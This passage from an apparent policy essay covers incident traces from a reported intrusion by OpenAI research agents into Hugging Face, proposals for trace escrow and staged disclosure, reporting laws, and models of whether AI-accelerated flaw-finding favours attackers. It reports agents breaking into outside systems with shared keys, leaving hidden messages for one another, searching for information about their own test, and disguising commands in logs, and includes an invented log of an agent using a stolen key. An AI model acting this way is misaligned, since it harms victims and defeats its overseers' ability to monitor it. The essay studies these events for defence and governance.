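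Swarm traces began by accident when three people at a start-up called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. While looking into this, they found fragments of scripts on public web pages, and over two weeks they collected and reassembled the rest. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings, although it had not known about this collection of pages, which had been public for more than two months.

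This is the only one of the three accounts that outsiders can check against data, but the data doesn't include the agents' private reasoning, and a script does not prove that an agent ran it successfully. The researchers' claim that none of these details had been public before is too strong. OpenAI's report had already disclosed, for example, that agents reached Hugging Face's messaging platform, though not that they searched it for information about their own test.

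### What redaction removes and what it leaves

Traces of an attack can contain live credentials, victims' data and working exploits, and each needs different treatment. Hugging Face's stolen credentials stopped working once it replaced them in July. Personal data doesn't expire, so someone has to remove it before publication. Exploits keep working on systems that haven't been patched. OpenAI told one supplier about the flaws its agents had used in the supplier's software and helped check the patches, but the supplier's other customers still had to install them.

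Searching for words that look like passwords would not be enough to remove all of this, because the agents had encoded their material in hundreds of different ways, sometimes in several layers, and a search cannot find a key in a block of data that nobody has decoded. The Swarm traces researchers therefore withheld every block they could not read. At the scale of METR's transcripts, people would have to leave most of the redaction to AI models. A live credential missed before publication would already be public by the time anyone noticed, whereas an error in METR's analysis could be corrected later.

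Redaction also makes traces less useful to defenders. OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised that they were investigating the same attack because credentials, a server name and an account name matched. A careful editor would delete such details among the first. A redacted public dataset is therefore a poor way to find other victims, and companies can do that better by exchanging the original records privately.

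A redacted trace still contains the order of the steps, the reasoning between them, and a record of which attempts failed. A skilled attacker could learn from this, but it would mostly add detail to OpenAI's own report, which already explains many of the steps. The larger concern is that someone could train an agent on the trace.

Developers can use agent traces to train a model through ordinary fine-tuning. They take traces in which the agent succeeded and train the model to produce each next action from the record up to that point. With enough examples, the model learns behaviors such as trying another route after an error. Redacting keys from the traces helps protect victims but does little to prevent this training, because traces with placeholders teach the model to look for keys and try them just as well as traces with real keys.

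OpenAI's report offers indirect evidence about both effects. Its main research model was training while agents could, by accident, reach the internet and leave one another messages. After OpenAI closed those routes, agents using the model found new ones. This suggests that experience of such behaviour carries over, although the model learned from its own attempts and not from a published dataset. In the other case, agents from a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access on 19 July. They needed no special training, and redaction would have removed what they relied on. Neither case measures how much a released dataset would improve another developer's model.

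The marginal risk also depends on who trains on the traces. A well-funded group can produce its own by running an open-weight model against practice targets, so publication would save it some time and money. A smaller group that cannot do this would gain more. Defenders training a detector need examples of both attacks and normal work, but they can often manage without the exploits themselves. Removing the exploits therefore makes the data lose more of its value for attackers than for these defenders. The exception is defenders who want an agent that tests systems by attacking them, because they need the same material as attackers.

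### An invented log, field by field

Suppose an agent has entered the systems of Larkfield, an imaginary supplier of medical equipment. Its trace contains this step:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Saturday, 02:14 |
| Reasoning | The key another agent shared should open the orders database. The task needs the delivery list. |
| Command | Request the delivery list from Larkfield's orders server with key LK-4471 |
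| Output | 212 rows of customers' names and addresses |
| Attached file | A script that exploits a flaw in the database software |
| Error | Access refused: this key does not open the payments database |
| Message to other agents | LK-4471 works for orders. Payments needs a different key. |

The timestamp helps Larkfield find the same event in its own logs and check that the trace is accurate. An attacker learns from it only that the agent was working at a quiet hour.

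Defenders can see from the reasoning that the agent wanted the delivery list, so Larkfield can look for its other copies of the list. Researchers gain an example of how an agent justifies using a key that does not belong to it, but so does anyone training an attack agent.

Larkfield gains most from the command, because it shows the server and the key. Staff can replace the key and search for every other use of it. Until staff replace it, anyone else who reads the entry can use the key too.

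Larkfield can see from the output which 212 customers to warn. Researchers have no use for the names, but a fraudster could use them to send convincing messages about deliveries.

The script is most valuable to the company that makes the database software, which can use it to reproduce the flaw and test a patch. An attacker could use the script against anyone running the software who has not installed that patch.

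The error shows Larkfield that the limit on the key worked. It also helps the next intruder avoid the same failed attempt, though this does little harm if Larkfield has already replaced the key.

The message shows that other agents know about the key, so Larkfield should replace it now instead of waiting until Monday. An attacker can learn a little from the message about how to divide up work.

A redacted version would leave out the key, the server's name, the customers and the script. It would still show that an agent used a shared key at night, took a delivery list and was refused access to the payments database. A researcher could use that to study the behaviour or write a general detection rule. Larkfield would need part of the original to recognise itself, and the software company would need part of it to fix anything.

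## Holding traces in escrow and opening them in stages

In the invented Larkfield log, the supplier needs the key, the database company needs the script, and a researcher needs neither. Under trace escrow, the developer would deposit one copy of the log with an independent custodian. After an incident, the custodian would give each party the part it needs, on a timetable everyone had accepted beforehand, so the developer could not decide afterwards which records to show.

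Nobody seems to have published a proposal under this name. The closest design is *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft technical standard. Under it, a company running an agent signs a record of every significant action and sends it to an "Evidence Custodian", a party with no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. The draft is one person's submission to the body that writes the internet's technical standards, and it was due to expire in October 2026. It deals mainly with proof, so the rest of an escrow scheme would have to borrow from existing practices for handling software flaws, warnings between companies and air accidents.

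### What goes in, and when

A developer may learn of an incident only after some of the evidence is gone, which is a weakness of the simplest rule, depositing traces after an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which Anthropic noticed in late September. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that the text that misled an agent may exist only before or during the run. It calls for incident reports to cover everything the agent could read, its memory, the origin of its data and how much autonomy it had in practice, so this information has to be saved while the agent is running.

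Continuous deposit is difficult because there are so many traces. OpenAI's search for past break-ins covered billions of runs. In a workable scheme, the developer would probably send a digital fingerprint of every trace immediately, and an encrypted copy of the whole trace whenever a model in a high capability tier was using tools. It would store the rest itself for a fixed period. European rules for high-risk AI systems require logs to be kept for at least six months, which would have been just enough in the Hugging Face case, where the agents began leaving notes in May and outsiders found their scripts in September.

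The draft standard covers "material" actions, such as payments, access to regulated data and lasting changes to outside systems. OpenAI's agents built their message board inside the company's own network, so a custodian using that definition might have missed the earliest warning.

### How tampering would show

Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Emirdag's remedy is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short number of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different number. For the *n*th record the company calculates

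*hₙ = H(cₙ, hₙ₋₁, tₙ, a)*

Here *H* is the hash function, *cₙ* is the hash of the record's content, *hₙ₋₁* is the result for the previous record, *tₙ* is the time and *a* identifies the agent. The custodian checks that each new record continues the chain, and may not delete or reorder the records it has accepted. If someone at the company later removed the step in which the agent used Larkfield's key, every value after that step would differ from the custodian's copy.

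The custodian can prove that a company altered a trace without reading the original, because the draft's records hold hashes of the agent's input, output and reasoning. This protects secrets, but the custodian can't produce the original from the hashes. Escrow therefore needs to include the contents too, at least for the runs most likely to cause harm.

A chain also cannot show whether a record was true when it was added. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) concludes that, in the Hugging Face case, outside records would not have stopped the agents' secret messages but would have made it harder to rewrite anything captured before the tampering. In the false entries that METR found, however, the agents made one command look like another as it ran, so a custodian would have preserved the false version. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls for a second record that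 the agent does not write, to compare with the first. After a break-in, the victim's own logs can serve as that record.

### Who holds the traces, and what opens them

Critical industries have had information-sharing centres since the late 1990s. Banks or power companies report attacks to their industry's centre, which warns the other members, usually without naming the victim. AI companies have a more limited arrangement. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but says it is unclear how they use it. Membership groups like these are good at passing on warnings but badly placed to judge a member's conduct.

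Air accident investigation is a better model for the custodian. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while a separate agency regulates airlines. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts, but the board writes the analysis. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which an independent body receives reports and a safety board investigates the root causes of serious incidents.

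The custodian also needs a rule for when to open a trace. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that Hoefer thinks are starting to supply a shared vocabulary. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The attack on Hugging Face easily fits this definition, and the message board probably does too. The agencies also define near misses as events that fell short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

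Even with a good definition, the developer usually learns of an incident first and has reasons to call it something else, so other people should also be able to ask for traces to be opened. Larkfield could send the custodian the stolen key and the time of the intrusion without knowing whose agent was responsible. If the custodian held traces from several developers, it could search all of them. After the July attack, such a search might have identified OpenAI's agents before the company did.

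### Who sees which version, and when

Security researchers have long had to decide when to publish dangerous information. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a fixed period for a patch, and then publishes. The period of secrecy is called an embargo. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team withholds the details for another 30 days while users install it.

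*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long it is best to delay disclosure. A public body sets the length of the embargo, and the software maker then chooses when to release a patch. The maker tends to patch later than would be best for everyone, because working faster costs it more and its customers bear much of the loss from attacks before the patch. The public body should therefore shorten the embargo to speed up the patch. A longer embargo does not always produce a better patch.

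The argument partly applies to traces. A developer bears the embarrassment and legal risk of publication, while most of the benefit goes to others, so a developer that chose its own date would wait too long. The countdown to publication should start when the custodian confirms an incident, not when the developer finishes its inquiry. But even after a patch, personal data stays sensitive and traces stay useful for training attack agents, so the parts of a trace that carry these risks need a permanent restriction.

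For Larkfield, the timetable might look like this. The periods are illustrations based on the precedents.

| When | Who | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Larkfield | Every entry about its systems, with the key and the customers' names |
| Day 1 | The database company | The script, and enough output to reproduce the flaw |
| Week 1 | Other AI companies and security teams | Commands and warning signs, without Larkfield's name |
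| Day 30 | The public | A short factual account |
| Day 120, patch or no patch | Vetted researchers | Every step with its reasoning, without personal data, on the custodian's computers |
| Within a year | The public | A final report with excerpts |

The day-30 account and the final report are modeled on aviation, where international rules ask investigators for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and a final one within a year if possible. Thirty days seems reasonable for a shorter account, since OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after connecting its agents to the intrusion.

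Aviation also has a precedent for the permanent restriction. US investigators may publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the recording itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* similarly proposes putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones. Under this timetable, the researchers Delangue had in mind would have to apply for access, which would hurt small teams without connections.

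### The terms OpenAI set for METR and Redwood

The closest anyone has come to opening traces under agreed conditions is METR and Redwood Research's visits to OpenAI. According to a New York Times story in The Indian Express, OpenAI invited three researchers for two days from 29 July and let them read the logs only in its San Francisco offices. It asked them back twice, for a total of six days, and they often worked until ten at night. Ajeya Cotra of METR said they did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

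OpenAI also set the period, 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research lists what fell outside it, including the agents' use of message boards during training since May and their continued break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the newspaper that the continued break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI relied on outside advisers it had hired, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings in its own, wider report.

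The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The other terms were better than critics suggest. The researchers took no payment, and METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Escrow would have let more people read the records for longer, and OpenAI would not have chosen the week, but those readers still would not have had the model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that investigators in a thorough inquiry should be able to read complete transcripts, run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data. A custodian of traces could supply only the transcripts.

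### Who pays, and who can be sued

Reading traces is expensive. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* notes that METR estimated its analysis of roughly one week of activity used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at list prices. OpenAI covered the cost, and another reader objects that METR's future access and free processing depend on OpenAI's goodwill. A custodian would avoid this dependence if the law required every large developer to pay a regular fee, whether or not its agents had caused trouble. Members' dues often fund information-sharing centres, and taxpayers fund air accident investigators.

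Liability is a harder problem because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and honestly. American aviation law has a useful compromise that lets people suing for damages use the facts the safety board collected as evidence, but not its conclusions. Under a similar rule, Larkfield's customers could still rely on the trace in court, but not on the custodian's opinion of who was at fault. The custodian would need insurance, because a leak from its store could harm people who had never heard of it.

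### Where escrow is weak

A store of attack records from several AI companies would be an attractive target because it would hold working exploits and live credentials. An AI agent trying to learn how a test is scored might want it as much as a spy would. Small independent organisations may not be ready to protect such a store. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The custodian could encrypt each trace and split the key between two institutions, but then it could not quickly search every deposit when a victim called. Storing credentials in a separate, searchable list of hashes would partly solve this.

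Privacy limits what the custodian should keep. Agents handle customers' messages and files, and most of those customers will never be involved in an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data even after an organisation has replaced the names. Deleting the traces of uneventful runs early would help, but it would also destroy evidence of some attacks that nobody has noticed yet.

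Developers will also object that traces reveal trade secrets. The objection has some merit, since a rival could learn from them how a model was trained to reason. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told the New York Times that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Giving traces to a custodian that competes with nobody addresses this concern better than publishing them, and developers have less excuse to refuse.

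Criminals won't deposit traces of their own attacks, but when they use a hosted model, the provider has at least part of the record and can deposit it without their consent. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* mentions one case of misuse of a hosted model, in which Anthropic reported that a China-linked group had used its Claude model for espionage. When criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider has a trace, and defenders are left with victims' logs and decoys. Escrow therefore mainly helps with accidents at AI companies and misuse of their services. That includes the Hugging Face attack, but escrow would miss more attacks as open models improve.

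### Reporting duties in the United States and Europe

A voluntary escrow would attract the most careful developers, so including the others depends largely on what the law can require. Current law requires reports, which companies write themselves, and none of the laws below appears to require companies to deposit traces.

California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that this period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or knows facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious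 injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report suspected incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

These duties require reporting to the state but not to the victim, so even a prompt report to New York would not by itself have warned the Australian agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent had entered.

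OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union about Hugging Face, but GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) finds that the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems define no log for an agent's session, so they do not fill the gap. GovAI wants reporting rules to specify which data developers must preserve, and to cover training, testing and internal use. Those two changes would help escrow most. Without the wider coverage, a developer could keep its riskiest experiments out of escrow.

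The US government relies on voluntary measures. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put an official in charge of designing the process. Congress has several bills, including Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act. That bill would give developers seven days to report to the Department of Commerce, which would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. It would also let companies file a first report and add to it later, which fits with opening traces in stages.

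Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Scott Franklin introduced the broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. It would require incident reports, plans for severe risks and independent audits, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it would also replace the state safety laws with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to widen incident reporting, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate that Democrats will control.

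## When faster AI helps attackers more than defenders

Trace escrow and incident reports help defenders learn from attacks that have already happened. To prevent the next attack, defenders have to close weaknesses before anyone uses them, and AI speeds up the work on both sides. The argument that this speed favours attackers has four premises:

1. AI models are quickly getting better at finding and exploiting flaws.
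2. When both sides search better, attackers gain first. Defenders gain later, and only if people install the fixes.
3. Installing fixes does not speed up as fast as the models do.
4. Attackers get the same models as defenders at about the same time.

The fourth premise defines "without containment." It is nearly always true of models with published weights and less often true of hosted models.

### What happens when both sides search harder

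*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the advantage between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. In one of its examples, a country builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so doubling the spending can more than double the protection. The balance can therefore shift when both sides spend more, even if neither gets ahead in spending.

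They applied the same idea to software. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, the number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender does not is, on average,

*E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N*

The number of flaws the attacker can use is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker few to use. With equal effort, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern, in which investment helps offence first and defence later, "OD-scaling".

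The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed some of these assumptions and found the same pattern. They also found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen if everyone uses similar automated tools, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expected automation to favour defence decisively in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

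The prediction also depends heavily on how the model defines the attacker's zero-days, which exclude any flaw the defender has found. That definition is correct, but an attacker can still use such a flaw on every machine that lacks the patch.

### A simplified example with 100 flaws

The numbers in this example are invented. A program has 100 flaws, and each side finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. Defenders write a fix for every flaw they find, and a share *r* of the fixes is rolled out.

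The attacker finds 100*p* flaws. Defenders have also found a share *p* of these, and rollout has closed a share *r* of the ones they found. The attacker is left with

*100p(1 − rp)*

usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if all fixes are rolled out (*r* = 1) | Usable flaws if half are rolled out (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

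When all fixes are rolled out, the result matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's. Attackers gain as tools improve from poor to middling, then lose that gain as tools become excellent. When half the fixes are rolled out, attackers keep gaining even as tools become excellent.

Better tools start to favour defenders once *p* passes 1/(2*r*). If *r* is 0.8, attackers gain until each side finds 62.5% of the flaws. If *r* is 0.5 or less, better tools never favour defenders. Even past the turning point, attackers may be better off than they were at the start. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, they end up with more usable flaws unless rollout is complete (*r* = 1).

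Containment changes the result because the two sides no longer have the same tools. If defenders find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find 10%, and half the fixes are rolled out, attackers have 5.5 usable flaws instead of the 49.5 they would have if they also found 90%. Defenders are better off than when both sides had poor tools, even with the same slow rollout. This is the best argument for keeping a strong model from attackers for a while, though it assumes that the defenders who get the model also maintain the program.

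### Who can use what is published

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing research that people could misuse leads to more harm or less. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and money to use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to get it to everyone who needs it.

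Publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. For model weights, this group is large because training a leading model costs far more than running one. It includes criminal gangs and small states as well as hospitals and universities.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI researchers have borrowed too much from the debate about publishing software flaws. That debate often favours openness for good reasons. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install updates automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so secrecy offers little protection.

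These reasons apply less well to releasing a model that finds flaws. Someone who plans to publish a single flaw can first warn the software's maker and wait for a patch, but releasing such a model lets others find many flaws at once, in software whose makers have had no warning. A developer could reduce the problem by running the model on widely used software before release and reporting what it finds, as vetted organisations do in early-access programmes.

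Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common defence of publication, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. When OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 text model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University reproduced and released it to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a field that can agree on rules, but a single developer that follows it while its rivals publish may achieve only a short delay.

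They tentatively conclude that publication harms security more often in AI than in computer security, mainly because AI can imitate people, and people's habit of trusting a familiar voice can't be patched. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. This also limits the 100-flaws example, since a model can help an attacker deceive an employee without finding any flaw in the software.

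### A timing example

In the next example, also invented, an attacker and a defender discover the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 30 days to build a working exploit. The defender needs 10 days to write a fix and 60 more to roll it out, so the last machine is patched on day 70. The attacker can therefore use the exploit for 40 days, from day 30 to day 70.

Now suppose AI makes the exploit and the fix ten times faster but does not speed up rollout. The exploit is ready on day 3 and the fix on day 1, and rollout ends on day 61. Exposure rises to 58 days, although AI sped up both sides' technical work equally. Defenders previously had time to install the fix on many machines before the exploit was ready, and most of that time is now gone. Even faster models would push exposure towards 60 days, the length of the rollout.

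The result depends on whether the exploit or the fix took longer to begin with. If the exploit had taken 10 days and the fix 30, exposure would have been 80 days, and the same speed-up would have cut it to 62. If AI also made rollout ten times faster, exposure in the original example would drop from 40 days to 4. Exposure also falls by a day for every day that defenders find the flaw before the attacker does.

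When a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new and find a flaw they had missed. AI models that read code quickly make this easier, which puts more pressure on people to install patches soon after release.

### How fast AI is improving at cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the most useful figures on the first premise. It gives models self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

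In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The first rate is nearly a threefold increase in a year, and the second is nearly sixfold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

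The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the best models properly. Fewer than half of the tasks have times from real experts, and the rest are estimates. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

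AISI also tests whether models can carry out longer attacks on two small simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the attack on the other, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. But the networks had no active defenders and the models started inside them, whereas a real intruder first has to get in and then avoid being noticed.

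These figures are evidence that attack skills are improving quickly. They are much weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders, because the tasks do not measure how well models write patches or help people install them.

### How fast attackers exploit and defenders patch

Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, estimates the average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days. A negative number means that, on average, attackers started exploiting the flaw before the patch was released.

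This makes the timing example look optimistic, because in these cases attackers started before defenders had a patch to install. However, the average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a great many never are. A few flaws exploited secretly for months can also lower the average considerably. Patches still matter when attacks begin before their release. In 2025 at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out, and three more did so afterwards.

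AI probably caused little of this change. Most of the fall happened before 2025, when models could do only short cyber tasks. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and still attributes the vast majority of intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Exploits started 32% of the intrusions it investigated and voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee, started 11%, so even perfect patching would leave attackers many ways in.

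The figures on rollout come mostly from Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which studies how quickly organisations deal with flaws that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists as already being used by attackers. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 the median time to patch such a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. More than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%. Exploited flaws also became the most common way into a victim's systems for the first time in the report's history, ahead of stolen passwords. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blame this more on the backlog of patches than on AI, although they expect new models to make it worse.

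*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), from Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records, counts every copy, on every machine, of the flaws CISA lists. Four weeks after a flaw was listed, 35% of copies were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% had no prospect of being closed soon. The median time from detecting a copy to closing it stayed at 9 days, whereas Verizon's 43-day figure measures the time until a flaw is patched in full. Defenders closed more copies than in any earlier year, but the backlog grew because the number they had to deal with had reached 527 million, nearly eight times as many as four years earlier.

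The Qualys figures give a rough idea of *r* in the 100-flaws example. If both sides find 90% of flaws and 65% of fixes are in place after four weeks, the attacker has about 37 usable flaws. If rollout eventually reaches 91%, about 16 remain, still more than the 9 that attackers had when both sides used poor tools. The comparison is loose because Qualys counts every copy of a flaw, while the example counts each flaw once.

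The example also treats *r* as fixed, but the Qualys data suggest it falls when the number of flaws rises. Between 2024 and 2025 the workload grew by 78%, and a larger share of it was still open after four weeks. Some organisations patch likely targets before CISA lists them. They closed 30% more copies this way in 2025, but these copies fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total. Models that find many more flaws would add to the same queue, so better searching could slow rollout.

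Qualys sells patching software and concludes that only automated patching will solve the problem, so its interpretation deserves some caution. Verizon interprets the data similarly, suggesting that they may show a "speed of light", or upper limit, for patching that relies on human approval. Three years of extra tools and official pressure have not made patching faster. The third premise therefore has good support for the years up to 2025, though neither company measured what happens when organisations let AI install patches on its own.

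### Attacks that AI has helped or carried out

Anthropic estimates that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the China-linked espionage campaign it detected in September 2025, which had about 30 targets. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 acted with more autonomy, since no person directed them to attack Hugging Face.

These two cases show that agents can run most of an attack, but few attackers seem to use them that way. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), of Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts to see how attackers used the company's models. Verizon included some of the results in its report. Attackers used AI for a wide range of work, from writing malicious software to covering their tracks, but less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. They mainly used AI to do familiar tasks faster and more often. The data cover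 only users of Anthropic's models who came to its attention, so skilled attackers who avoided detection or ran an open model are missing. Verizon warned that its assessment might be out of date by the time it was published.

Familiar attacks can still do a lot of damage if defenders are slow to put defences in place. Most known techniques have known defences, but an attacker who repeats one a thousand times will succeed wherever the defence is missing. This fits the argument about rollout better than the idea that AI will invent new kinds of attack.

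On 22 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) describes AI as shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The agency heads wrote that the timeline for advanced models to transform attack and defence "is not years, it is months". They also expected AI to improve defence, but "over time".

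The statement contains no measurements, so it is expert judgement from people who may have seen classified evidence. The agencies advise patching faster, replacing systems that no longer get updates, and disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet. Each step speeds up the rollout of patches or reduces the number of machines that need them. The agencies were especially worried about operational equipment, such as industrial controls, which owners rarely update.

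### The case that defenders come out ahead

The argument that AI favors defenders starts from the finite number of flaws in a program. Each fix removes a flaw for good, and an attacker who uses a flaw risks revealing it. If models become good enough to find nearly all the flaws in a program, there will be little left to exploit. Attackers and defenders who use the same models will also tend to find the same flaws, so attackers will run out of flaws to exploit sooner.

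Most programs change, and each new version can add flaws, so the argument works better for a program that nobody changes. The supply of flaws also seems large, since OpenAI counted hundreds of previously unknown ones in Linux. Defenders probably still have some way to go before they find most of the flaws, and in the 100-flaws example attackers gain most before they do.

The ability to scan code before release is a stronger argument that faster AI helps defenders, as it was for published tools, because a flaw fixed then needs no patch rollout. Suppose a software company finds and fixes 90 of a program's 100 flaws before release. An attacker who finds 90% of the remaining ten has 9. If the company had released the program first and rolled out only half the fixes, 55 flaws would remain and the same attacker would have 49.5. If the attacker uses the same model as the company, the number will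 probably be lower than 9, because that model has already missed those ten flaws.

This advantage does not extend to software already in use. It also weakens with time, because an attacker can search the program a year later with a better model than the company had. The company can search again too, but it then has to release patches and depend on customers to install them. Scanning before release will therefore protect new software much sooner than old software.

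Some fixes also reach everyone at once. A company that runs a website or an online service can change the code on its own servers without customers having to do anything, and many phones and web browsers update themselves. In these cases *r* is close to 1, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's more hopeful prediction applies. Abbasi's proposal to let software install patches without waiting for human approval would extend this to ordinary companies. The main obstacle is that a bad patch can stop a hospital or a factory from working, so their staff have good reason to test patches first.

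Finally, Brian Williamson argues that sophisticated attackers will eventually get capable models anyway, so restrictions mostly hold back defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe reasonably point out that the most capable attackers are only part of the total. Many others could use a strong model but could not build one, and these are the attackers a restriction delays. The delay lasts only as long as open models trail the best hosted ones, and if defenders don't install fixes in that time, the same flaws will still be there when attackers get the model. A restriction also does little good if it keeps the model from most defenders, because then few of them can use it to find flaws.

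The argument that faster AI helps attackers more than defenders is strongest for software that is already in use and slow to update, and weakest for new software and services that one company can fix centrally. Open release of a strong model is therefore most dangerous for organisations such as water companies and hospitals, which own a lot of old equipment and have few security staff.

### Why biology may favour attackers more

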